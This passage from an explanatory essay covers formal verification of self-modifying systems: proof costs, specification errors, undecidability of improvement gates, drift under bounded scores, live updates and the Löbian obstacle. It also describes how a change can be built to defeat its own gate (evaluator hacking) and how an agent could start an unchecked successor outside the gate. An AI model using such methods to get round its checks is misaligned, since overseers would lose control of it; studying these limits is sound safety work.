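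These figures do not give a reliable ratio of old effort to new. Four weeks is elapsed time, and the reports do not state how many people worked on the project or for how many hours. The CompCert agents had a complete proof to copy from. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which relays reporting by Wired, notes that DeepMind also benefited from earlier verification by the Signal Foundation and has not disclosed what the computing cost. Even so, a few weeks is a large reduction for proofs of this size, which no longer normally require person-years of expert labour.

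A self-modifying system would need proofs much faster than that. The Signal proof covers one compiled program, and the next release of libsignal will compile to different machine code. None of these reports measures how long the agents would take to update the proof.

*ProofCoder* (2026) measured the cost of smaller proofs by testing AI systems on 200 lemmas (intermediate statements) from a software-verification competition. Using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier system called AutoRocq proved 43.0% of them at an average cost of $0.68, and one configuration of ProofCoder proved 55.5% at $0.52. The average time was 10 minutes for AutoRocq and 12 minutes for ProofCoder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and AutoRocq did substantially better with a newer one. For a gate, the proportion proved matters more than the price. If each change needed ten such lemmas, and each lemma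 had an independent 90% chance of being proved, the system would find all ten proofs for only about 35% of changes. The gate would have to reject or delay the rest, however good they were.

### Writing and reading the specification

The DeepMind researchers quoted by Tom's Hardware put most of their effort into specifications rather than proofs, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Lean's checker can verify 6.5 million lines of proof without human help, but people have to trust the security specifications and processor descriptions it checks them against, which run to about 26,000 lines. That is 1/250 as much to review, but still several times as long as SafeJIT's entire C code.

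Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of labour. People review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties, while agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties. Cryptography suits this approach because published standards already describe what the code must do. Most software has no such standard. Metz, reporting for The New York Times on companies that want to verify software with AI, points out that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

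AI models can also draft specifications, but if one model writes both the specification and the code, both can contain the same misunderstanding. *FCP* (2026) tested this on small programming tasks. The researchers had models translate each task into formal requirements, checked code against the requirements on a large but limited range of inputs, and then tried to prove the results for all inputs. Of 1,535 requirements that passed the limited check, 1,517 were also proved for all inputs. The proofs exposed one deliberately planted bug that the limited check had missed because the bug appeared only after six calls. On a task about gift cards, however, two separate formalizations misread the original request in the same way, so the models' code satisfied every formal requirement and still did the wrong thing. *FCP* concludes that proofs give more assurance that code meets its formal requirements,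 but not that those requirements match the original request.

Xataka reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting its own exams. This restriction would slow down a self-modifying agent whenever it tried to do something new. If the booking agent made its routine faster, it could keep the old specification, and a machine could check the proof without human help. If it began to sell more tickets than there are seats, to allow for cancellations, the rule c ≥ 0 would forbid the change. Someone would have to decide whether to relax the rule, because the agent's proof could not settle that question.

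## Why no automatic check can accept exactly the good changes

A gate that requires a proof with every change will reject good changes whose proofs nobody has found. A better gate would be both sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad change, and complete, meaning that it never rejects a good one. Results from the theory of computation show that no program can achieve both for every possible change, even with faster computers and better proof tools. However, these results depend on conditions that designers can often avoid.

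### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Running the program answers the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If one did, someone could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then made the answer wrong, by running for ever if the answer was "finishes" and finishing if the answer was "runs for ever".

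Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this limit to program behaviour in general. It covers every property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

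The booking program shows why the theorem holds. Take any program X that does not touch the seat counter c, and put it in front of the faulty routine that sells a seat without checking whether any are free:

`run X; then c := c − 1`

This routine sells a seat on a full train, taking c below zero, if and only if X finishes. A gate that could always determine whether a routine keeps c at or above zero could therefore determine whether any program X finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

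### A change that runs the gate on itself

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this kind of reasoning to software that changes itself. In their model, an agent is a program, and a proposed change is another program that would replace it. Each program has a true score, J. To keep the proof simple, they used a single task, the input 0:

`J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, finishes and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0`

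Replacing p with q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate, V, receives both programs and must always finish with a decision. Moser and colleagues proved that no such gate is both sound and complete for all pairs of programs.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a program q that does the following:

1. Run V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
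3. If V rejects, output 1.

Because V always finishes, q does too. The gate makes a mistake whatever it decides:

| Decision on q | Output of q | J(q) | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

Step 1 requires q to run the gate on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, shows that this is always possible, although it looks circular. For any procedure that turns the code of one program into the code of another, the theorem guarantees that at least one program behaves the same as the program the procedure makes from it. Here the procedure takes a program e and produces one that runs V on the proposal to replace p with e, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if it rejects. The program that the theorem guarantees is q.

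The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others, such as a success rate on a benchmark or an expected reward in a simulated environment.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof techniques are classical and that, for gates, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof shows how to construct, from the gate's own code, a change that is bad if accepted and good if rejected. They describe this as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system exploits its evaluator instead of improving at its task. They also published a version of their main proofs for the Lean proof checker.

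### Search, randomness and secrecy

A self-improving system may not need to judge every change correctly. It could make progress by finding one good change in any list of proposals that contains one. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it is about classifying programs, not finding them. However, Moser and colleagues proved separately that such a search is also impossible.

Their search procedure, S, receives the current agent and the code that generates a list of proposals. It must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none. For any S, they constructed a generator whose first proposal, q, runs S on that same generator, then outputs 0 if S chooses q and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of the old agent, which outputs 0. If S chooses q, then q is no better than the old agent. If S does not choose q, then q is an improvement,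 and S has either returned a useless copy or wrongly reported that there was nothing to find.

Randomness does not remove the limit. Suppose a gate tosses coins, finishes however they fall, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. It can then use only a limited number of tosses on any one change, so an ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a gate that is always correct, which the first theorem rules out.

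Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because an agent may learn to predict the gate's decisions by questioning the reviewer, studying earlier acceptances and rejections, or reading leaked comments. A gate that adapts to its past decisions has the same problem, because for every state it can be in, some change defeats it.

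The theorems cover only programs that compute their decision from the two versions alone, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the automated loop. However, their theorems do not show that people would judge the hardest cases any better.

### What a proof-checking gate misses

A gate can easily be sound, by rejecting every change, or complete, by accepting every change. A gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof, such as the Gödel machine's, is also sound and is more useful than one that rejects everything. However, Moser and colleagues showed that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements.

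Their argument is that a computer can list every change the gate would ever accept, by generating all possible proofs and keeping the correct ones, but cannot list every true improvement. Let q be a program that outputs 1. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p does not output 1, so a complete list of improvements would eventually include the replacement of every program that doesn't. A computer could then decide whether any given p outputs 1 by running p while generating the list, until either p outputs 1 or its replacement by q appears. That would solve a version of the halting problem, which no program can do.

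The gate's list must therefore leave out some improvements. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a programmer could complete the list by adding them by hand.

For this simple score, the gate misses an improvement only when the old agent fails and the proof system cannot prove that it fails. If the old agent is known to fail, a record of the run in which the new agent outputs 1 proves that the new agent is better. This does not contradict the first theorem, because the gate in that theorem is given only the two programs and no proof.

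Requirements that cover an unlimited number of cases are harder to prove, even when everyone understands the old version perfectly. Consider a routine that carries out these steps for sale number n:

1. Run X for n steps.
2. If X has finished by then, sell a seat without checking that one is free.
3. Otherwise, sell a seat only if one is free.

The routine keeps c at or above zero forever exactly when X never finishes. No sound proof system can prove the routine safe for every X that runs forever, because we could then solve the halting problem again by listing the proofs. In any such system, some safe versions of the routine therefore have no proof of safety.

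Nobody needs a booking routine that contains an unrelated program, so rejecting these versions does little harm. In ordinary use, a proof-checking gate probably rejects far more good changes because a proof exists but nobody finds it in time, as happened with many of the lemmas in the *ProofCoder* tests.

### Checking within a budget

The limits no longer apply if the gate evaluates a bounded score on a finite list of proposals. The bounded score, J_T, is 1 only if a program outputs 1 within T steps. Moser and colleagues proved that the following search works:

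1. Run the current agent for at most T steps and record its bounded score.
2. Generate the next proposal, and skip it if this takes longer than a set limit.
3. Run the proposal for at most T steps.
4. If its bounded score is higher than the current agent's, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2, and stop after B proposals.

The search always finishes, and any program it returns raises the bounded score. If the generator produces all B proposals within its limit and at least one is an improvement, the search finds one.

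A proposal can no longer defeat the search by running it. The search runs many programs for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps itself. A proposal that ran the whole search would exceed the time limit and score 0, and the search would correctly reject it. The limits can differ between changes, but the gate must be able to compute them before it starts.

For an agent that acts in an environment, Moser and colleagues also assume a fixed number of rounds, a finite set of actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computation in each round, and exact known probabilities and rewards. The gate can then calculate the agent's expected reward by considering every possible sequence of observations. With 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there could be 10²⁰ sequences, so the calculation may take far too long in practice. Exact probabilities are also rarely known in real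 environments. If the gate can only approximate the reward, it can remain sound by accepting a change only when the estimated gain is clearly larger than the possible error.

### How accepted changes can make an agent worse

The guarantee for the bounded score covers one change at a time and does not extend to the true score. Over many changes, true quality can fall even though every change passed its gate, a problem called drift. Moser and colleagues constructed a sequence of programs in which every change passes its gate and true quality falls at every step.

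Suppose an agent has six tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right, and its bounded score is the number it gets right within T steps. In the table, "fast" means a right answer within T steps, and "slow" means a right answer that takes longer.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
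| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The faster answer raises the bounded score, and the wrong one doesn't lower it, because slow and wrong answers both count as zero. A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score therefore accepts all three changes, and the final agent fails half the tasks the original could do. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

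None of these programs runs the gate or is designed to deceive it, so the time limit that stops self-referential proposals does not prevent drift. The example is artificial because the slow programs simply wait before they answer. A real agent could show the same pattern if changes made it quicker on short tasks but less accurate on long ones. How much this matters depends on the value of a slow answer. The true score gives a slow answer full credit, but a customer who has to wait an hour for a train ticket may value the answer less.

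As a remedy, Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the usual time limit for each change and occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a larger one. If the larger limit is long enough for the slow answers, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the loss becomes visible. The testers need an earlier version's score under the same limit to detect the loss, and they need to keep an earlier version if they want to restore it.

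A re-evaluation after the third change would reveal the damage only after two worse versions had been in use. Any fixed limit can also miss losses on tasks that take longer. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly drift can grow if the proposals adapt to the re-evaluation schedule.

### Live updates

Researchers on ordinary software found a similar limit thirty years earlier. In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) defined what makes a live update valid and proved that no algorithm can decide validity in general. They also gave sufficient conditions for validity for programs in a procedural language, a common type of language in which programs consist of procedures that call one another.

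Under their definition, an update is valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. This can take arbitrarily long, so deciding whether an update is valid resembles the halting problem.

A live update can fail even when the old and new versions are both correct. Hayden, Smith and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, give the example of a web server that counts the commands it processes. The old version adds one to the count when it reads a command, and the new version adds one when it carries out the command. If the update takes effect between these two moments, the server counts the command twice.

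The same researchers measured how well imperfect checks work. They took successive releases of three server programs and applied each update at every distinct moment during a set of tests, which gave 14.2 million update tests. They then compared rules for when an update may take effect:

| Rule | Failures allowed | Share of successful updates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.87 million (13%) | 100% |
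| Never while a function that the update changes is still active | About 495 (0.003%) | 59% |
| Never if the remaining old code would use data or functions whose type has changed | About 49,000 (0.34%) | 68% |
| Only at points that a programmer has chosen, at the start of loops that handle requests | None | 0.14% |

The programmer's update points excluded almost all the moments when an update would have succeeded, but the servers returned to those points so often that the extra delay was usually less than a millisecond. In a self-modifying system, a check that rejects most good changes may also be acceptable if it still accepts enough good ones. The tests showed no failures, which is evidence but not proof, since they could have missed some.

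*A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions* (Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the same project, also interprets the 1996 result to mean that any fully automatic check must allow some incorrect updates, forbid some correct ones, or both, but may still be highly effective.

The 1996 definition of validity also has its own problem. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, by Hayden, Magill and colleagues, illustrates it with a new version of the file server vsftpd that limited the number of connections from each host. If a host already has more connections than the limit and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches a state that the new version allows. By the definition, this update is then invalid and one that closed every connection would be valid, although users would want their connections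 preserved.

Hayden, Magill and colleagues therefore let programmers specify what a server's users should experience, for example that a value stored before the update is still there afterwards. Their tool combines the old and new versions into one program, which existing verification tools can check for every permitted update time. Despite the general limit, one of these existing tools proved such properties for many of their small example programs. Another, which explores a program's possible paths less exhaustively, could analyse all their examples, including updates to the Redis database. Checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version.

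### Whether a verified property persists

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues for a much stronger limit: an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a property stays the same, meaning that the program and its successor both have it or both lack it. He then concludes that even when a program is known to have the property, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will.

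The preprint's own example shows that this conclusion does not follow. The property in the example is that a program gives an answer for every input. The rule of change turns each program into one that answers only the input 0 and runs forever on all others, so no successor has the property. If a program is known to have the property, the correct prediction is therefore always that its successor will lack it. It is undecidable whether the current program has the property, but the conclusion is about programs already known to have it.

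No algorithm can decide, for every change a safe program might make to itself, whether the changed program will be safe. Suppose a safe booking program has an unrelated program X in its memory, and its next change will make it run X and then sell a seat without checking that one is free. The changed program is safe exactly when X never finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every X whether it finishes.

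Persistence is undecidable for some rules of change but easy to prove for others. For example, if each change adds 1 to every number a program outputs, a program with no negative outputs will never produce one, even though its behaviour changes every time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of changes can remove the limit, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

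His proof also assumes that if two programs behave identically, their successors do too. Agents that edit their own source may not meet this condition. For example, the Self-Taught Optimizer gives its program text to a language model, which could change two programs differently even if they behaved identically.

The preprint also argues, correctly, that any check of a finite set of inputs will pass some program that is correct on those inputs and wrong on others. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. A proof checker avoids this limit because it checks reasoning about the code, and the four-line proof about the seat counter covers every starting value. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every verifier that finishes, although Gumbau Mezquita extends it to all of them on the grounds that none can inspect a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs.

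His claim that only a general AI could adequately supervise another has a similar weakness. A small proof checker can check a proof written by a far more capable system, although it cannot settle every question about that system.

### How much the limits rule out

Moser and colleagues describe their impossibility theorems as worst-case results. The theorems rule out a gate that is right about every change to every program, but they do not show that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates cannot exist. They also do not show how often a gate would encounter a change it could not judge. A gate can reject such changes, which would be a serious loss only if many of them were valuable.

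Designers can also restrict the language in which a system writes its changes. In a newsgroup discussion of self-modifying code, Monnier (2014) pointed out that the halting problem is trivial for languages such as Coq and Agda, in which every valid program finishes. The packet filters in the early work on proof-carrying code could only jump forwards, so they always finished too. In such a language, a gate could find a program's true score on any single task by running it.

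This restriction is not enough for requirements that cover an unlimited number of cases. The booking routine that runs X for n steps always finishes each sale, but its safety over all sales still depends on whether X would ever finish.

A stronger restriction is to allow only changes that designers have already proved safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, which they define as its outputs meeting a stated requirement. They propose building models from a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment, and also requiring every model to halt.

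Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that a guarantee for one finite machine does not extend to all finite machines, but designers need a guarantee only for the systems they intend to build. Gordon's agents used the same idea on a small scale when they removed arrows from their plans without further verification. But a system restricted in this way cannot make improvements that require any other kind of change.

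*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) derives a statistical limit for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe. This limit also differs from the ones above, and it does not apply to sound verification gates.

AI agents that edit themselves usually write in unrestricted programming languages, and they may learn to predict their gate's decisions. However, Moser and colleagues note that automated research systems have limited computing time and make a finite number of proposals. Exhaustive checking is therefore possible for them in principle. The main remaining risk is that the bounded score differs from what their designers want, as in the example with six tasks.

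## Why a system cannot simply prove its successor trustworthy

The gates described so far check one change at a time. A self-improving system could avoid much of that work by proving once that its successor will make only good changes, since the same argument would then cover later successors. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, blocks the most direct form of this proof. This difficulty is separate from undecidability and would remain even if the system could instantly find every proof that exists.

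### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and suppose that T includes ordinary arithmetic. T can then express statements about its own proofs, because arithmetic can encode a proof as a number. If □P means "T proves P", Löb's theorem is:

`if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P`

Anyone who relies on T believes that, for any statement P, if T proves P, then P is true. According to the theorem, T can prove this implication only for statements it already proves.

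The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. Make a new theory, T′, by adding the axiom "P is false" to T. T′ proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T cannot create a contradiction. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T′, so T′ proves its own consistency.
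4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. The axiom "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to agents that build their own successors. Yudkowsky announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that in a purely logical system, trust between generations would come from a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions are true.

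A design that Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe shows where this proof fails. Their agent has two parts and chooses each action in three steps:

1. The suggester, a sophisticated program that nobody needs to trust, proposes a command and a proof that the command is no worse than a safe default.
2. The verifier, a simple program, checks the proof.
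3. If the proof is valid, the agent carries out the command. Otherwise it carries out the default.

Suppose the booking program worked like this, with "safe" meaning that the seat count never goes below zero, and with all proofs written in T. Its suggester now proposes replacing the whole agent with a successor that has a better suggester and the same verifier. The natural argument for the replacement has three lines:

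| Line | Claim | Can T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe | Yes, from the successor's code |
| 2 | If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe | Not for actions in general |
| 3 | Every action the successor takes will be safe | Only with line 2 |

Line 2 has the form □P → P. Let P be the claim that selling a seat on a full train is safe. If T could prove line 2 for that sale, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the sale safe, although simple arithmetic shows it is not. T would then be inconsistent, and the verifier would accept any command. This is the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that Russell and colleagues traced to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

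The old agent would not need line 2 if it proved in advance that every future action of its successor is safe. It would then have to predict all those actions, which is unrealistic if the successor is better than the old agent at finding them. Reasoning about a more powerful agent, which Kumar and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, is possible only in abstract terms.

### A weaker theory in each generation

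Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can vouch for a weaker one. Designers could start with ordinary arithmetic, T₀, and form T₁ by adding axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Repeating this gives a sequence:

`T₁₀₀ proves: if T₉₉ proves P, then P`

`T₉₉ proves: if T₉₈ proves P, then P`

An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 replacements the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, even though the process is meant to improve the agent.

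Starting at a billion instead of 100 only delays the end of the countdown. Starting with a theory that includes every numbered one doesn't help either. A system using that theory can approve a successor at any level, but the successor has to be at some particular level, and the countdown begins there.

The abstract of the 2013 paper claims that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but that these only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. One approach from this line of research, model polymorphism, replaces the number with a parameter, κ:

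`T(κ+1) proves: for every number n, if T(κ) proves P(n), then P(n)`

The agent's proofs must work whatever level κ stands for. Each generation can therefore use the same text, with κ standing for a lower level each time, and designers do not have to specify the number of generations in the code.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their results to environments that are deterministic but partly unknown, and only very crudely to environments with probabilities. Logic is monotonic, so a theorem remains a theorem when the agent adds new axioms, but new evidence can lower a probability. A successor that has learned more may therefore reject a conclusion that its predecessor's argument relied on. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

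### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, carried out one step of this kind in software. They used HOL4, the proof assistant behind CakeML, whose higher-order logic (HOL) can make general statements about functions and properties as well as about numbers. Their method justifies the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" as follows:

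1. Assume that a large cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so great that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one.
2. Use it to construct, within HOL, a model of a second copy of HOL. The model is a collection of mathematical objects of which everything in the inner copy's axioms is true.
3. HOL is sound, so if the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true in the model.
4. Show that φ means the same in the model as it does outside. It follows that φ is true.

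The fourth step is necessary because a symbol such as "+" could mean something different inside the model than outside it. Their software generates theorems that connect the two meanings, including theorems about user-defined terms.

None of this contradicts Löb's theorem, because the outer logic has an assumption that the inner one lacks. The outer logic corresponds to T₁ and the inner one to T₀. Model polymorphism requires a stronger assumption, an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, and the guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

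MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Fallenstein wanted to build the software because people who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. Indeed, the most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, a feature that lets one definition apply to many types of data, and earlier theoretical work had given no obvious sign of it.

### A small agent in Botworld

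Kumar and Fallenstein then tried to build a complete agent for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, program, build and destroy one another. They wanted to write a robot that could replace itself with a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives.

By January 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the suggester and verifier, and part of the proof that the design was correct. Two problems slowed them. First, the agent has to run a suggester that it did not originally contain. CakeML could not yet compile and run new code inside a running program, so they copied the suggester's text into the agent's program. Sewell and colleagues' Eval later provided the missing operation.

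The second problem was size. Each proof from the suggester had to refer to a copy of Botworld, a definition of the robot's utility and the machinery for model polymorphism, all expressed in the inner logic. The running time of the researchers' original software grew faster than the number of definitions, so they began a replacement that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms.

Kumar estimated that the agent would take four person-years, in addition to more than 25 already spent on the tools it relied on. He thought it was possible but harder than expected. AI agents that write proofs would probably reduce the work now, but they would not remove the need for specifications, which Kumar and Fallenstein also emphasized. Their slides describe proofs about AI systems in general as premature because it was still unclear what such proofs should establish.

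### Agents that weigh probabilities

Another approach is to stop requiring proofs of safety and let the agent choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. It defines one version of an agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second.

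They studied updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before observing its situation. One version of the theory chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. For any policy π, let eff(π) be a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. The first theorem assumes fairness, which means that only outward behaviour affects the result:

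`if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility`

Since π and eff(π) behave the same way, they have the same expected utility. Therefore, no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification, and the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying. An agent that plans every response in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again, although green both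 times would have paid more.

Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the second theorem assumes that these coordination failures do not occur. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then try more detailed assumptions, but they call all their results mathematical sketches and write that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

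The theorems also hold for any utility function. An agent whose utility rewarded overselling trains would have just as little reason to change itself, so this kind of trust preserves whatever goal the designers gave the agent, good or bad.

### One failure in a billion changes

Bukatin thinks that MIRI's focus on the Löbian obstacle derailed its research on self-modifying systems and kept it from getting stronger positive results. He thinks the practical aim is to make disasters less likely, not to guarantee safety.

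Yudkowsky also rejects absolute safety as the aim. His argument for proof concerns how risks accumulate. He wants a system to be able to go through a billion successive self-modifications without a significant independent chance of catastrophe at each one. If each change carried an independent risk of one in a billion, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about the same as for a one-in-a-thousand risk repeated a thousand times:

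`1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%`

Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per change. Yudkowsky concludes that average results on a set of test problems are not good enough evidence for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as those to the code that represents the system's goals.

Proofs from the same axioms need not add risk with each change, because their conclusions are all true if the axioms are. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the axioms are false, and that nothing else can go wrong. The total risk is then one in a thousand, whether the system makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky expected this kind of reasoning to suit at least the early stages of self-modification, which would take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

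Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that logic is not the only way to prevent independent risks from adding up. He suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory. Benja Fallenstein, Kumar's co-author, worked out what this might mean. Let Xₜ be a measure of the system's quality after t changes, between 0 and 1, where 0 is a permanent catastrophe. Suppose that, given everything known at the time, the expected quality after the next change is never lower than the present quality:

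`E[Xₜ₊₁ | information at t] ≥ Xₜ`

Because quality is never above 1, its expected value at any later time cannot exceed the probability that it is still above 0. A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes, even if every change involves some randomness.

Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the requirement without showing how to meet it. Yudkowsky asked where the initial probabilities would come from, since ordinary statistical testing gives no guarantee once the system moves to a new kind of situation. Steinhardt answered that some statistical tests don't assume unchanging conditions. He also thought the restatement was useful because it suggests a rule of accepting a risk only when the expected new information will reduce later risks enough to compensate.

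Steinhardt's other objection was that an agent can choose changes that are easy to verify. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every transition that might occur between them, and check each one. More generally, it could require a safety proof with each change. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with that proposal. People judge such an agent safe because they believe that whatever it proves safe is safe, but the agent cannot use this argument about its successor. The first system in a long series would need a general argument of this kind because it could not understand the design of the millionth. Steinhardt was not persuaded. He said that he knew of no concrete example in which the obstacle arose, and that his experience with program analysis suggested otherwise.

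One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement also questioned the model's relevance, arguing that AI might take so many forms that work on any single model would probably be useless. Yudkowsky accepted that the paper was far from describing a realistic AI, but compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. He argued that such a description does not produce a practical chess program, but that anyone who cannot give it does not yet understand the game.

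The arithmetic is a good reason to use shared, reliable reasoning for long series of changes. It is a weaker reason to work on the Löbian obstacle in particular, because a system can have a proof for every change without proving that its own theory is sound. Proofs also remove the accumulating risk only while the axioms and the specification stay the same. Each new specification adds another chance of having specified the wrong thing.

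### What a fixed verifier can still do

The obstacle does not arise for an outside gate that checks individual changes. Such a gate needs a proof about each new seat-selling routine, not a proof that everything T proves is true. If T is sound, the gate works correctly, and every accepted change must also leave the gate intact, the count stays at or above zero after any number of changes.

The people who build the gate must believe that T is sound, and they cannot justify this belief within T. They can use a stronger theory, as Fallenstein and Kumar did, or rely on long experience with T. One stronger theory is enough, because the gate uses T for every generation. The countdown from T₁₀₀ is a problem only when each version must use its own theory to justify its successor's.

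In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for applying this method to programs that can inspect and change themselves, including those that can change the meaning of the language they run in. She writes that if each modification has to carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system. She suggests that this could lead to new ways of organizing self-improving systems.

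A system can even replace its proof checker if the gate requires a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would accept. This can be proved in T because it is a claim about how two programs behave. No proof in T can show that the new checker accepts only true statements, because T would have to establish its own soundness. The system could therefore install a faster checker for the same theory, but it could not justify a move to a stronger theory in this way. The designers would have to decide whether to accept the new axioms.

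Fallenstein's concern about distant successors applies most clearly to systems that act outside the gate. If the booking agent wrote a second agent and started it on another company's computer, the gate would check the decision to start it but none of the second agent's later changes. The designers could forbid such actions or require every new agent to contain the same verifier. Without such a rule, the first agent would have to prove in advance that the second one's future decisions were safe, and would face the Löbian obstacle again.

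## How a proved program can still fail

A gate with a sound theory can keep the seat count at or above zero through any number of changes, but only if everything else it relies on works. People express their intention as a specification. The proof shows that the program's code meets the specification under a model of the environment, and a proof checker confirms the proof. A compiler and a loader turn the code into a running program, which the hardware executes. Each of these steps can fail while the proof stays the same, and each change to the program can bring back a problem that engineers had fixed.

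### A program, a model and the world

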